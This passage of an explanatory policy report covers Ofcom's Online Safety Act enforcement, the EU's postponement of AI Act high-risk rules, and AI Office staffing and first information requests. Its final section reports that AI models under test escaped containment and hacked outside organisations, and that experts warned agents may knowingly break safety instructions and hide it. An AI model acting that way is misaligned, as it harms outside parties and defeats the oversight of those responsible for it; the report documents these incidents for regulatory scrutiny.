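Ofcom began investigating larger companies later. It opened a case against X in January 2026 and one against Aylo, the provider of Pornhub, in September. In October it began to investigate whether Meta had properly assessed the risks on its services. By early December, none of the three cases had led to a fine.

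### Unpaid fines

In April 2026 LBC reported that companies had paid £55,000 of about £3 million in fines. All £55,000 came from Itai Tech, which ran a "nudification" site.

Ofcom's audited accounts record £1.112 million of online safety penalties received in the year to March 2026, far more than LBC's figure. But that line must include fines under the older rules for video-sharing platforms, because it shows £1.875 million for the previous year, when Ofcom had not yet fined anybody under the Act. Ofcom fined the company behind OnlyFans £1.05 million under the older rules in March 2025. If that payment arrived in the year to March 2026, only about £62,000 remains for the Online Safety Act, which is close to LBC's figure.

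Some of the fines were not yet due in March, and Ofcom has issued more since. By the end of June, it had imposed £6.1 million in fines on nine companies that were based abroad or gave no location, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2026). Ofcom refused to disclose how much of this it had received, so outsiders cannot check what it has collected since March. The requester had offered to accept a broad band, such as "£100,001–£1 million", but Ofcom replied that the law forbids it to release information about particular businesses.

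Ofcom can collect large fines. In the same year, it received the £21 million it had fined Royal Mail, which has offices, vans and a licence to protect in Britain. A pornography company registered in a country with weak ownership disclosure rules may have no assets in Britain to seize.

To recover an unpaid fine abroad, Ofcom has to find the company's assets or the people behind it, and then hope that a foreign court will recognise a British judgment. It also can't ask a British court to block a site only because the owner hasn't paid. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) explains that blocking requires a continuing breach of the Act's duties.

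City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’* (2026) reports that Ofcom fined 4chan a further £520,000 in March 2026, mostly for having no age checks, and that 4chan's lawyer replied with a picture of a hamster. Ofcom also threatened daily penalties of £500 from 2 April until 1 June at the latest. These could add only about £30,000, which gives a company that won't pay half a million pounds little reason to comply.

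Ofcom was also slow to prepare for refusals like this one. On 9 July 2026, nearly nine months after the first fine, it said in response to another information request that it had not started recovery proceedings in any court and had no written policy on recovering these fines. Eleven days later, it announced that it had begun work on pursuing every company that had missed its deadline.

A fine can also be judged by whether the company starts to comply. AVS Group, which runs 18 adult sites, introduced new age checks after Ofcom fined it £1.05 million in December 2025, although according to LBC it had not paid by April. Youngtek Solutions had brought in checks before its £600,000 fine in May 2026. According to Ofcom (2026), another provider did so around the time of its £730,000 fine in September. The threat of a fine or a block seems to work on companies that want to keep their British customers.

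### The investigation of X

The case against X is the most important test so far of how Ofcom handles a large company. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 about sexual deepfakes made with Grok and opened a formal investigation a week later.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since opening |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Ofcom opens the investigation | 0 |
| 15 January | X announces measures to stop Grok making intimate images of people | 3 |
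| 17 February | Ofcom announces tests of X and Grok, using its own accounts and devices | 36 |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows the case to illegal content | 275 |
| 2 December | Case still open, with no provisional notice | 324 |

In the week after opening its investigation into X, Ofcom sent the company legally binding requests for information, and it later sent more. Ofcom (2026) said in February that such investigations typically take months and that it was treating this one as urgent.

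Ofcom also investigated whether X protected children from pornography, and found that accounts without a verified age could still open age-restricted material in some circumstances. This flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside this part of the case, without deciding whether X had broken the law, to make faster progress on the rest. Ofcom may return to these duties if new information appears, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

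The quick fix probably helped users more than a ruling a year later would have. But X paid no penalty for the failure, and other platforms did not find out what Ofcom considers a breach. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Grok would still produce sexualised images of people, even when users said the subjects had not consented. If that is right, X's January measures did not solve the problem that started the case.

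Ofcom has had some success with X through negotiation. In May 2026, X promised to review suspected terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, and to assess at least 85% of it within 48 hours of a user's report (News4JAX, *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down*, 2026). X met the agreed speed targets in its first quarterly report, but in October Ofcom was still concerned about how X handled such material.

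At 324 days, the case had already lasted three months longer than the whole Fapello case. Any provisional notice, X's reply and a final decision were still to come, so a penalty before 2027 was very unlikely.

### Which chatbots the Act covers

Parliament wrote the Act mainly for social networks and search engines, and it fits chatbots badly. The Act does not cover a chatbot that doesn't let users interact with each other, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. Many ordinary chatbots now search the web, so the Act covers some of what they produce, but not all of it.

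The Act's duties on illegal content cover some images made with Grok but not others. When the Grok account on X makes an image and a user posts it, the image is content on a social network and X has duties to deal with it. When somebody makes the same image in the standalone Grok app and does not share it, those duties do not apply. In February 2026 Ofcom said it could not investigate the app for creating illegal images. It was considering whether xAI, which made Grok, had broken a narrower rule that requires age checks on services that publish pornography.

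Ofcom put only the search function of OpenAI's ChatGPT in Category 2A, the group for large search engines, alongside Google Search and Bing. It said this did not extend the category's extra duties to the rest of the chatbot.

The rule on pornography can apply to AI tools that the Act's other duties don't cover. Itai Tech's site, Undress.cc, used AI to make naked pictures of clothed people, and Ofcom fined the company for having no age checks. The fine followed the Act's wording but did not address the main objection to such a site, because an adult who proved their age could still have used it on a photograph of a colleague.

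The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation of X and xAI on 3 February 2026. It is examining how the companies developed and used Grok, including whether they processed personal data lawfully. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had recommended in July 2025 that the government legislate to cover generative AI services. In February 2026, after the Grok images, ministers promised to bring all chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content. If ministers use the same system of codes, chatbot companies can expect another delay between the law passing and their duties taking effect.

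### Is Ofcom too cautious?

Campaigners have criticised both the content and the timing of the codes. When Ofcom published the first set in December 2024, the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, complained that it contained no measure aimed specifically at illegal suicide and self-harm material on social media. The foundation thought Ofcom had asked platforms to do little more than they already did. In February 2024, the Commons Public Accounts Committee had already warned that people would be disappointed if they did not see improvements quickly. At the time, Ofcom expected to finish implementing the Act in 2026.

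The early results give the critics some support. EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026) reports that Ofcom found no significant change in the share of children who came across harmful content during the first nine months of the child-safety duties. That is a short period, and companies were still introducing age checks. Visits to pornography sites from Britain fell by a third after July 2025, but Ofcom does not yet know how much of that fall was among children.

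Ofcom argues that haste would backfire. Companies can ask a court to review a code or appeal against a fine, and they will look for any step that Ofcom skipped or any measure that it cannot support with evidence. Ofcom wants decisions that, in its words, "are robust, effective, and that they stick". The Wikimedia case shows that the risk of legal challenge is real. Wikimedia, a respected charity with a sympathetic argument, sued over regulations that had been in force for less than three months, though its challenge failed.

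The argument applies most strongly to companies like X and Meta, which have lawyers, British revenue and strong reasons to appeal. It applies much less to the small overseas providers that received nearly all of the early fines. Many of them never answered Ofcom's letters, and a well-reasoned decision does not make it easier to collect a fine from a company that ignores it. For these cases, Ofcom needed a plan to find assets abroad and ask courts to block sites, which it could have prepared while writing the codes.

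## Why did the EU postpone AI rules it had already adopted?

The EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because the documents explaining how to follow them were not ready. The Act had fixed application dates, so the EU could delay the rules only by amending the law. The amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. In Britain, by contrast, a late code from Ofcom automatically delays the duty that goes with it.

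The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is stand-alone systems used for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and border control. The second is AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and toys.

### What the high-risk rules depend on

A company that provides a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act doesn't specify how accurate a hiring tool has to be or how to test one.

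The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are supposed to supply this detail in harmonised standards. The Commission sends them a formal request, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text. Interested parties can comment on the draft in a public enquiry, and a formal vote normally follows. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the Act and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From that day, a system that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that regulators then have to prove that the system breaks the rules.

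Companies can prove that they meet the Act's requirements without using the standards, though this takes more work and a regulator may disagree. For some manufacturers, a missing standard can also rule out self-assessment. EU product laws sometimes let a manufacturer assess its own product if it applies harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps this option only if it also applies standards, or technical specifications issued by the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for the system. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor, and member states were also late in setting up the arrangements for approving assessors.

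The Commission also has to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. A system with a listed use can be exempt from most of the rules if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. A company whose software ranks job applications needs to know whether that exception covers the software. For general-purpose models, a code of practice gives similar help, but following a code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the rules.

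### How late the documents were

| Document | Due | Arrived | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | May 2025 | 10 July 2025 | In use |
| Guidelines on what counts as high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Draft on 19 May 2026 | Final version expected by the end of the year |
| Standard on quality management | April 2025, then August 2025 | 12 July 2026 | Presumption of conformity since 14 October |
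| Standard on cybersecurity | April 2025, then August 2025 | Not finished | Publication planned for January 2027 |
| Standards for the other eight areas | April 2025, then August 2025 | Not finished | In development |

The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act was final. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024 and missed the April 2025 deadline. The Commission then replaced its request, partly to match the Act's final wording. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) set a new deadline of 31 August 2025. That gave the drafters ten weeks, and they missed this deadline too.

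In September 2025, CEN and CENELEC presented their progress to officials from the member states. Their slides, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give the second deadline as August 2026, a year later than the Commission's request does. The later date may have been a mistake, but it was closer to their own forecast, which put the first standards in the second half of 2026, when companies would already have to comply or would soon have to.

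They said progress was slow because the standards were complex and the first of their kind, people from more than 20 countries had to agree on them, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. Starting before the law was final probably slowed the work too.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the key AI standards by the end of 2026. Under these measures, a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its public enquiry could skip the formal vote (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). CEN and CENELEC also put most new AI projects on hold, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reports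 that a new calendar set strict time limits for dealing with comments.

Because of these shortcuts, companies may have to start with a standard that has known flaws. When a standard skips the vote, the drafters leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. The process was also hard for outsiders to follow. An organisation writing a report on it questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on JTC 21, and later complained to the European Ombudsman. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

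EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to give companies a presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission published its reference on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That publication came eighteen months after the original deadline and ten weeks after companies were first supposed to comply. EN 18286 covers how a provider organises and documents its work. Companies that need a standard for testing a system's accuracy still have to wait, because the other standards were all in development in October, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

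The guidelines on what counts as high-risk were less technical, and the Commission was responsible for them itself. It still missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 by three and a half months, then published only a draft. Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* says the high-risk rules are likely to affect far more organisations than the rules on banned practices or general-purpose models, which the Commission had issued guidance on in 2025. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives 23 June as the closing date for comments, but the consultation stayed open until 23 July, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026).

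The code of practice for general-purpose models was about ten weeks late. The law firm Beauchamps thinks the likely cause was disagreement over the code's scope and enforceability, with some participants wanting more flexibility and others stronger safeguards. The EU did not postpone the duties the code explains, which began to apply 23 days after it came out.

### From proposal to law in eight months

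The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. It first planned to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of the standards. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission would decide when enough standards and other support were available. The duties would start six months after that decision for stand-alone systems and twelve months after it for AI in products. If the Commission made no decision in time, they would start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

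This resembles the British system but adds a final date. Its one clear advantage was that the duties would start early if the standards came early. But companies would have known their deadline only six or twelve months ahead. The Commission could also have delayed the rules by holding back its decision, and the industry experts on JTC 21 would have had some influence over when their own employers had to comply.

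Parliament preferred fixed dates, so in its negotiating position it dropped the link to the standards and made the Commission's two final dates the only ones. It adopted this position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council kept the fixed dates in the deal they reached on 7 May. Their main reason was legal certainty, since a company can plan more easily for a date in the Official Journal than for a Commission decision that might not come. The drawback was that the rules could no longer start before those dates.

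Parliament gave final approval on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and they signed the text on 8 July. The EU published it on 24 July. An EU regulation normally enters into force twenty days after publication. That would have been 13 August, too late to stop the old deadline from taking effect, so legislators shortened the wait to three days.

The process took eight months, whereas the AI Act itself took more than three years from proposal to publication. "Politics can move just as quickly as technology," said Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, in a press release reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. For most of that time, though, companies had to prepare for a deadline that was still legally binding but would probably move. In 2025 Beauchamps had told its clients that the Commission might postpone further rules, but that they should carry on preparing.

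### What moved and what did not

| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one official test environment ("sandbox") in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
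| Ban on "nudifier" systems and systems that make child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The EU postponed the high-risk rules by sixteen months for stand-alone systems and by twelve months for AI in products. The main high-risk duties will now apply to companies almost three years and five months after the AI Act's publication in July 2024, and the last of them just over four years after publication.

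For some systems, the effect of the delay will last much longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council of the EU made clear in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that this exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, even units sold later. A company that launches a hiring tool in early 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged after December 2027 without following the high-risk rules. Under the old dates, it would have had to follow them from the start. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

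Many other parts of the Act kept their dates, including the duties for general-purpose models and the AI Office's powers to enforce them. The bans on practices such as social scoring had applied since February 2025, and on 2 August 2026 chatbot providers had to start telling people they were dealing with an AI, as the law firm Cooley explains.

The Omnibus also changed the content of some rules. It moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act's high-risk regime and into a separate law on machinery, and narrowed the definition of a safety component. Companies now only have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient. But legislators rejected the Commission's plan to stop requiring companies to register when they decide their own listed system isn't high-risk, and only simplified the form.

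Parliament added the ban on nudifiers, tools that make people in photographs appear naked, to the Commission's proposal, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). Unlike Britain's section 138, the ban also applies to the companies that supply the systems. A provider breaks it by putting a system on the market for this purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design and the system lacks adequate safeguards. An organisation that uses a system breaks the ban only if it uses it to make such material. For material depicting adults, the ban covers only realistic images, video and audio of identifiable people who have not consented, so it does not cover cartoons.

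### The arguments over the delay

Parliament and the Council argued that starting on time without standards, guidance or national authorities would have raised companies' costs too much and put the rules at risk. A company that built its own testing system in 2026 might have had to rebuild it when the standard arrived. Authorities in different countries could also have interpreted the same vague duty differently. Kokalari said the changes made the rules "more workable in practice". Banks, which use AI to decide who gets credit, also welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

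In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the Act places excessive demands on high-risk systems and that the Omnibus left this problem in place. In Raposo's view, the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only give Brussels more time. People who want strict rules can agree that the delay solved nothing. If the duties are reasonable, the delay leaves people without their protection for sixteen months, and if they are excessive, they will still be excessive in December 2027.

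The delay will also tempt more companies to wait next time. A company that spent money in 2025 to be ready for August 2026 gained little from it, while a competitor that did nothing saved the money and got another sixteen months. The law firms that advise these companies seem aware of the temptation. Cooley told its readers not to "stand down on compliance planning", and Lewis Silkin warned against treating the new dates as an invitation to delay.

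The strength of the case for postponement depends on whether companies could have complied without the standards. For most stand-alone systems they could have, though with extra cost and uncertainty. The duties were published in July 2024, and among these systems only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor. The case is stronger for AI in products, because without a standard, a manufacturer can lose the right to assess its own product. But manufacturers already had until August 2027 to comply.

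The nudifier ban also weakens the argument. Its test of "reasonable and adequate" safeguards is about as vague as the high-risk duties, and no harmonised standard defines it. Legislators gave some examples of safeguards, such as filtering prompts and training models to refuse, and gave companies just over four months from publication to comply. Checking whether a system produces naked pictures is easier than checking whether a hiring tool is accurate and fair, but legislators were still willing to impose a duty without a standard when they thought the harm was urgent.

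The AI Act also lets the Commission issue its own technical rules, called "common specifications", if the standards bodies miss their deadline. By September 2025, CEN and CENELEC had missed theirs, but the Commission had no specifications ready either. The Commission may have lacked the time and expertise to write them, but the delay was still not entirely the fault of CEN and CENELEC.

A better compromise would have been to start the duties on time and delay the fines, as the EU had done for general-purpose models. Companies acting in good faith would have had time to adjust without the threat of a penalty, and those that had prepared early would not have been put at a disadvantage. Systems launched in 2026 and 2027 would also have had to follow the rules from the start. This would not have helped manufacturers that needed an outside assessor and could not find one, but the EU could have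 postponed the rules for them alone.

### Will the new dates hold?

Because the dates are fixed, the rules could again be due to apply before the standards are ready, as in 2026. If that happens, companies will again argue for a delay, and they can now cite the first postponement as a precedent. Colorado has already postponed its AI law more than once. Parliament and the Council wrote that they wanted to avoid further delays and that the Commission should have the supporting documents in place "in due time", but they added no penalty for lateness and no automatic fallback.

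By 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for stand-alone systems apply, the Commission still has to publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale. Its guidelines for AI in regulated products are due by 1 August 2027, a year before the duties for those products apply. The Commission also has to request further standards that cover the AI Act and the product laws together. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes this as a way to spare companies from following two sets of standards. JTC 21 will probably have to write many of the new standards while it is still finishing its first set.

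EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the remaining standards will take. It took about eight months from the start of its public enquiry to adoption, and another three to reach the Official Journal. At that speed, a draft has to enter its enquiry by about January 2027 to give companies a presumption of conformity on 2 December 2027. To also give them the six months the Commission first proposed for applying the standard, the enquiry had to start by about July 2026. The cybersecurity draft entered its enquiry on 7 May 2026, with publication planned for 12 January 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. If the Commission's check again takes three months, companies will have between seven and eight months to apply it.

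## Who enforces the EU AI Act, and do they have enough people?

National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules on AI systems, and the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. In June 2026, ten months after the deadline, only nine of the 27 member states had finished naming their authorities. The AI Office was better prepared, with 71 people in its two main enforcement units by the time its powers began in August. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. It is less certain whether 71 people are enough to do more than request information.

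Which authority supervises an AI system depends partly on who built the system and the model it runs on. When one company makes both a general-purpose model and a product that runs on it, such as a chatbot, the AI Office supervises both. It also supervises AI inside the very large platforms and search engines that the Digital Services Act regulates. National authorities supervise other systems, such as a hiring tool that a small firm builds on another company's model. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises AI that the EU's own institutions use, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

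### Nine countries out of 27

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, tracks which countries have designated the two authorities that the Act requires, one for market surveillance and one for notification. Its count of 17 June 2026 looks like this:

| Progress | Countries |
|---|---|
| Both authorities designated (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
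| Draft law, announcement or only one authority (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither authority designated (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Several of the nine were late as well. Denmark's law took effect on the deadline, 2 August 2025, but Italy's followed in October, Slovenia's in November and Finland's in January 2026.

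The count of nine is hard to compare with the Commission's March 2026 list, which had contact points for eight countries. A contact point is a single market surveillance authority whose name a government has sent to the Commission. Spain has designated one, but the Future of Life Institute puts Spain in the middle group because its notifying authority was still only a proposal. The two counts may therefore cover different countries, so the difference doesn't mean that exactly one more state finished designating its authorities that spring.

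Denmark's law implementing the AI Act was in force more than two months before Italy's, according to the institute's own dates, but the institute calls Italy the first member state to pass such a law. The Italian law covers more than the choice of authorities, which may be why Italy gets the credit.

The total has probably risen since June. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in February, six months after the deadline, and Greece expected a draft that month. Poland's lower house passed its law on 11 June and sent it to the upper house. But when enforcement began in August, the European Commission was still reminding governments to designate their authorities properly and give them enough resources.

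Some of the delay comes from complicated designs. The Dutch government proposed ten authorities and a Latvian report suggested 12 to 14, while Cyprus gave the whole job to its Commissioner of Communications. But Ireland appointed 15 market surveillance bodies and still finished before most of the others. Ireland used a statutory instrument and Hungary used a government decree, while Germany and Poland chose to pass Acts of Parliament. Poland also wants to create a new commission, which takes longer than giving an existing office another task.

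Governments have been much better at naming the bodies that protect fundamental rights, and all 27 have done so. These bodies, such as ombudsmen and data protection authorities, can demand companies' documents on high-risk systems. Austria named 19 of them and Belgium 20, although neither had appointed anyone to carry out market surveillance.

The AI Act also requires enforcers to have adequate staff, money and technical resources, but a ministry that adds AI to its telecoms regulator's duties may provide none of them. Probably fewer than nine countries had a working enforcer in June.

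### What can the Commission do about a late government?

The Commission can open an infringement procedure against a member state that breaks EU law. The Commission first sends a letter of formal notice, may follow with a "reasoned opinion", and can then take the state to the EU's Court of Justice. It does not appear to have started this procedure against any state for lacking the authorities the AI Act requires.

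In November 2026 the Commission sent letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for failing to designate authorities under another law, the EU's deforestation regulation, or to notify it of them, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). Bulgaria's failure concerned only rubber, so the Commission regards even a partly missing authority as a breach worth pursuing. But the letters came almost three years after that law's deadline of 30 December 2023. If the Commission takes as long with the AI Act, its first letters will go out around June 2028, half a year after the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin.

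The lack of authorities in some countries does less harm now that the high-risk rules, which will be the biggest part of their work, have been postponed. But the Act's bans already apply. If a local company sells a nudifier in a country with no market surveillance authority, nobody there can enforce the AI Act's ban, though the police or the data protection authority may be able to act under other laws.

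### From dialogue to fines

The rules on general-purpose models applied for a year before the AI Office could enforce them. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely during that year on a panel of independent scientists, whose alerts would let the office look into dangerous models. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, when ten of the twelve months had passed, according to *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026).

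During that year the office held "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discussed with companies how they assess and reduce risks. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to go further:

1. It can request documents and information under Article 91 of the Act.
2. If the answers are not sufficient, or the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can appoint experts from the panel to do this and demand access to the model, including its source code.
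3. Under Article 93, it can require a company to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can have the company restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.
4. The Commission can fine the company under Article 101, by up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Christoph (2026) estimates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that a fine of 3% of global turnover would cost Alphabet, Google's parent company, more than €9 billion. The 7% maximum that some coverage attributes to the office applies to banned practices.

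The Commission can fine a company before a case ends if the company gives misleading answers or refuses access for an evaluation. A case can also end without a fine. If a company offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case, as it often does in competition cases. This may be the most likely outcome for a company that wants to keep selling in Europe. How well it works depends on how specific the commitments are and whether anybody checks that the company keeps them.

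### Thirty-six, 71 or 140?

Journalists and officials have given very different figures for the AI Office's staff, mostly because they were counting different parts of it. The AI safety unit deals with risks from the most advanced models, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Another unit deals with regulation and compliance. The rest of the office does other work, including helping European companies develop and adopt AI.

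In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. More than 40 were in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In late July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported 36 people in the unit that evaluates advanced models. Days later, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported 71 people in the safety and compliance units combined.

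| Date | Whole office | Safety and compliance units | Safety unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | | |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | | More than 40 |
| Late July 2026 | | | 36 |
| About 1 August 2026 | | 71 | |
| Late September 2026 | | | About 40 |

These figures are fairly consistent. About half of the office works in the two enforcement units, and a little over half of those people work on safety. The difference between 36 and "more than 40" matters little in practice, and could come from staff leaving or from whether the count includes temporary staff and vacancies.

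The Commission expects the two units to gain about 40 posts during 2027, for a total of roughly 110. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, and Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 in the two units. In May 2026, Voss and four colleagues from other political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources were not growing in line with its tasks. The think tank and the lawmakers all want tougher enforcement, so their targets are not neutral estimates of the staff needed.

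The AI Office has far more staff per company than Ofcom. It sent its first requests to a few dozen companies and has about two enforcement staff for each, while Ofcom has one staff member for roughly every 60 companies it covers. But the AI Office's work is much harder than checking a website for age controls. To test a developer's claim that its model won't help with a cyberattack, someone has to run demanding tests on the model and interpret the results. The office's workload is also growing, because the Digital Omnibus made it responsible for AI products as well as models, and it has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

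Access to models was an obstacle as well as staff numbers. In the months before August, the office and its outside evaluators had trouble getting access to some advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos. More engineers would not have solved that problem, but the power to demand access might.

### Why the office struggles to hire

In autumn 2025 the EU AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought the total to about 160, but the following June Virkkunen said only that the office had more than 140.

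Pay is part of the explanation. Recent vacancies offered $55,000 to $120,000 a year with very low taxes, which is good money for an academic but far below what a leading AI company pays. Recruitment takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The staff must be EU citizens, and the Commission is under political pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Many of the Europeans who know how to test advanced models have moved to the United States or live in cities such as London and Paris, and don't want to move to Brussels.

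Senior posts also stayed empty for a long time. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but in autumn 2025 the office still had no one in that post and no head of its safety unit. By August 2026 the adviser's job had gone to Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has grown much faster than the EU's AI Office. It opened in 2023 and had around 250 staff by August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. It can pay above the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Transformer found at least two people who had left the AI Office for the British institute that year.

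The two bodies do different jobs, however. The British institute has no law to enforce and cannot fine anyone, so it can put most of its effort into research, which is probably more attractive to a machine learning expert than compliance work. The AI Office also needs lawyers and investigators who can build a case that survives an appeal. Neither Britain nor the EU has yet combined legal powers like the EU's with a team of experts as large as Britain's.

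The scientific panel gives the EU a partial way around its hiring rules. Its 60 members include Canadians, Americans and Britons, among them Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The office can appoint panel members to carry out evaluations, so it can draw on more expertise than its own 36 or 40 safety staff have. But most members work in universities, according to the European Commission, and cannot spend every week supervising AI companies.

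### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 31 July, Anthropic announced that its models had also hacked into three outside organisations during testing, as Fortune (2026) reported.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations panel of 40 experts, examined the OpenAI case and concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the company had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that the next one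 would be stopped.

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that include loss of control and cyberattacks. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by the end of July. Its formal powers did not begin for another two days. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained about the hacking that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

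The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The enforcement lag was 773 days, counted from the AI Act's publication in July 2024. The Act's own timetable accounts for 751 of those days and the AI Office for the other 22, close to Ofcom's 23 days.

More than 30 companies received questions in that first round, mostly about copyright. The Commission wrote to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Only some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked them how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing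 a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

These were gentle first steps. The office headed its letters "Simple request for information", and a company that ignores such a request receives another before it risks a fine.

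By 9 October the Commission had demanded information about the incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. The office had judged the documents that both companies volunteered to be insufficient. In November it asked for more information. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the scientific panel helped write questions about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether anyone in the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

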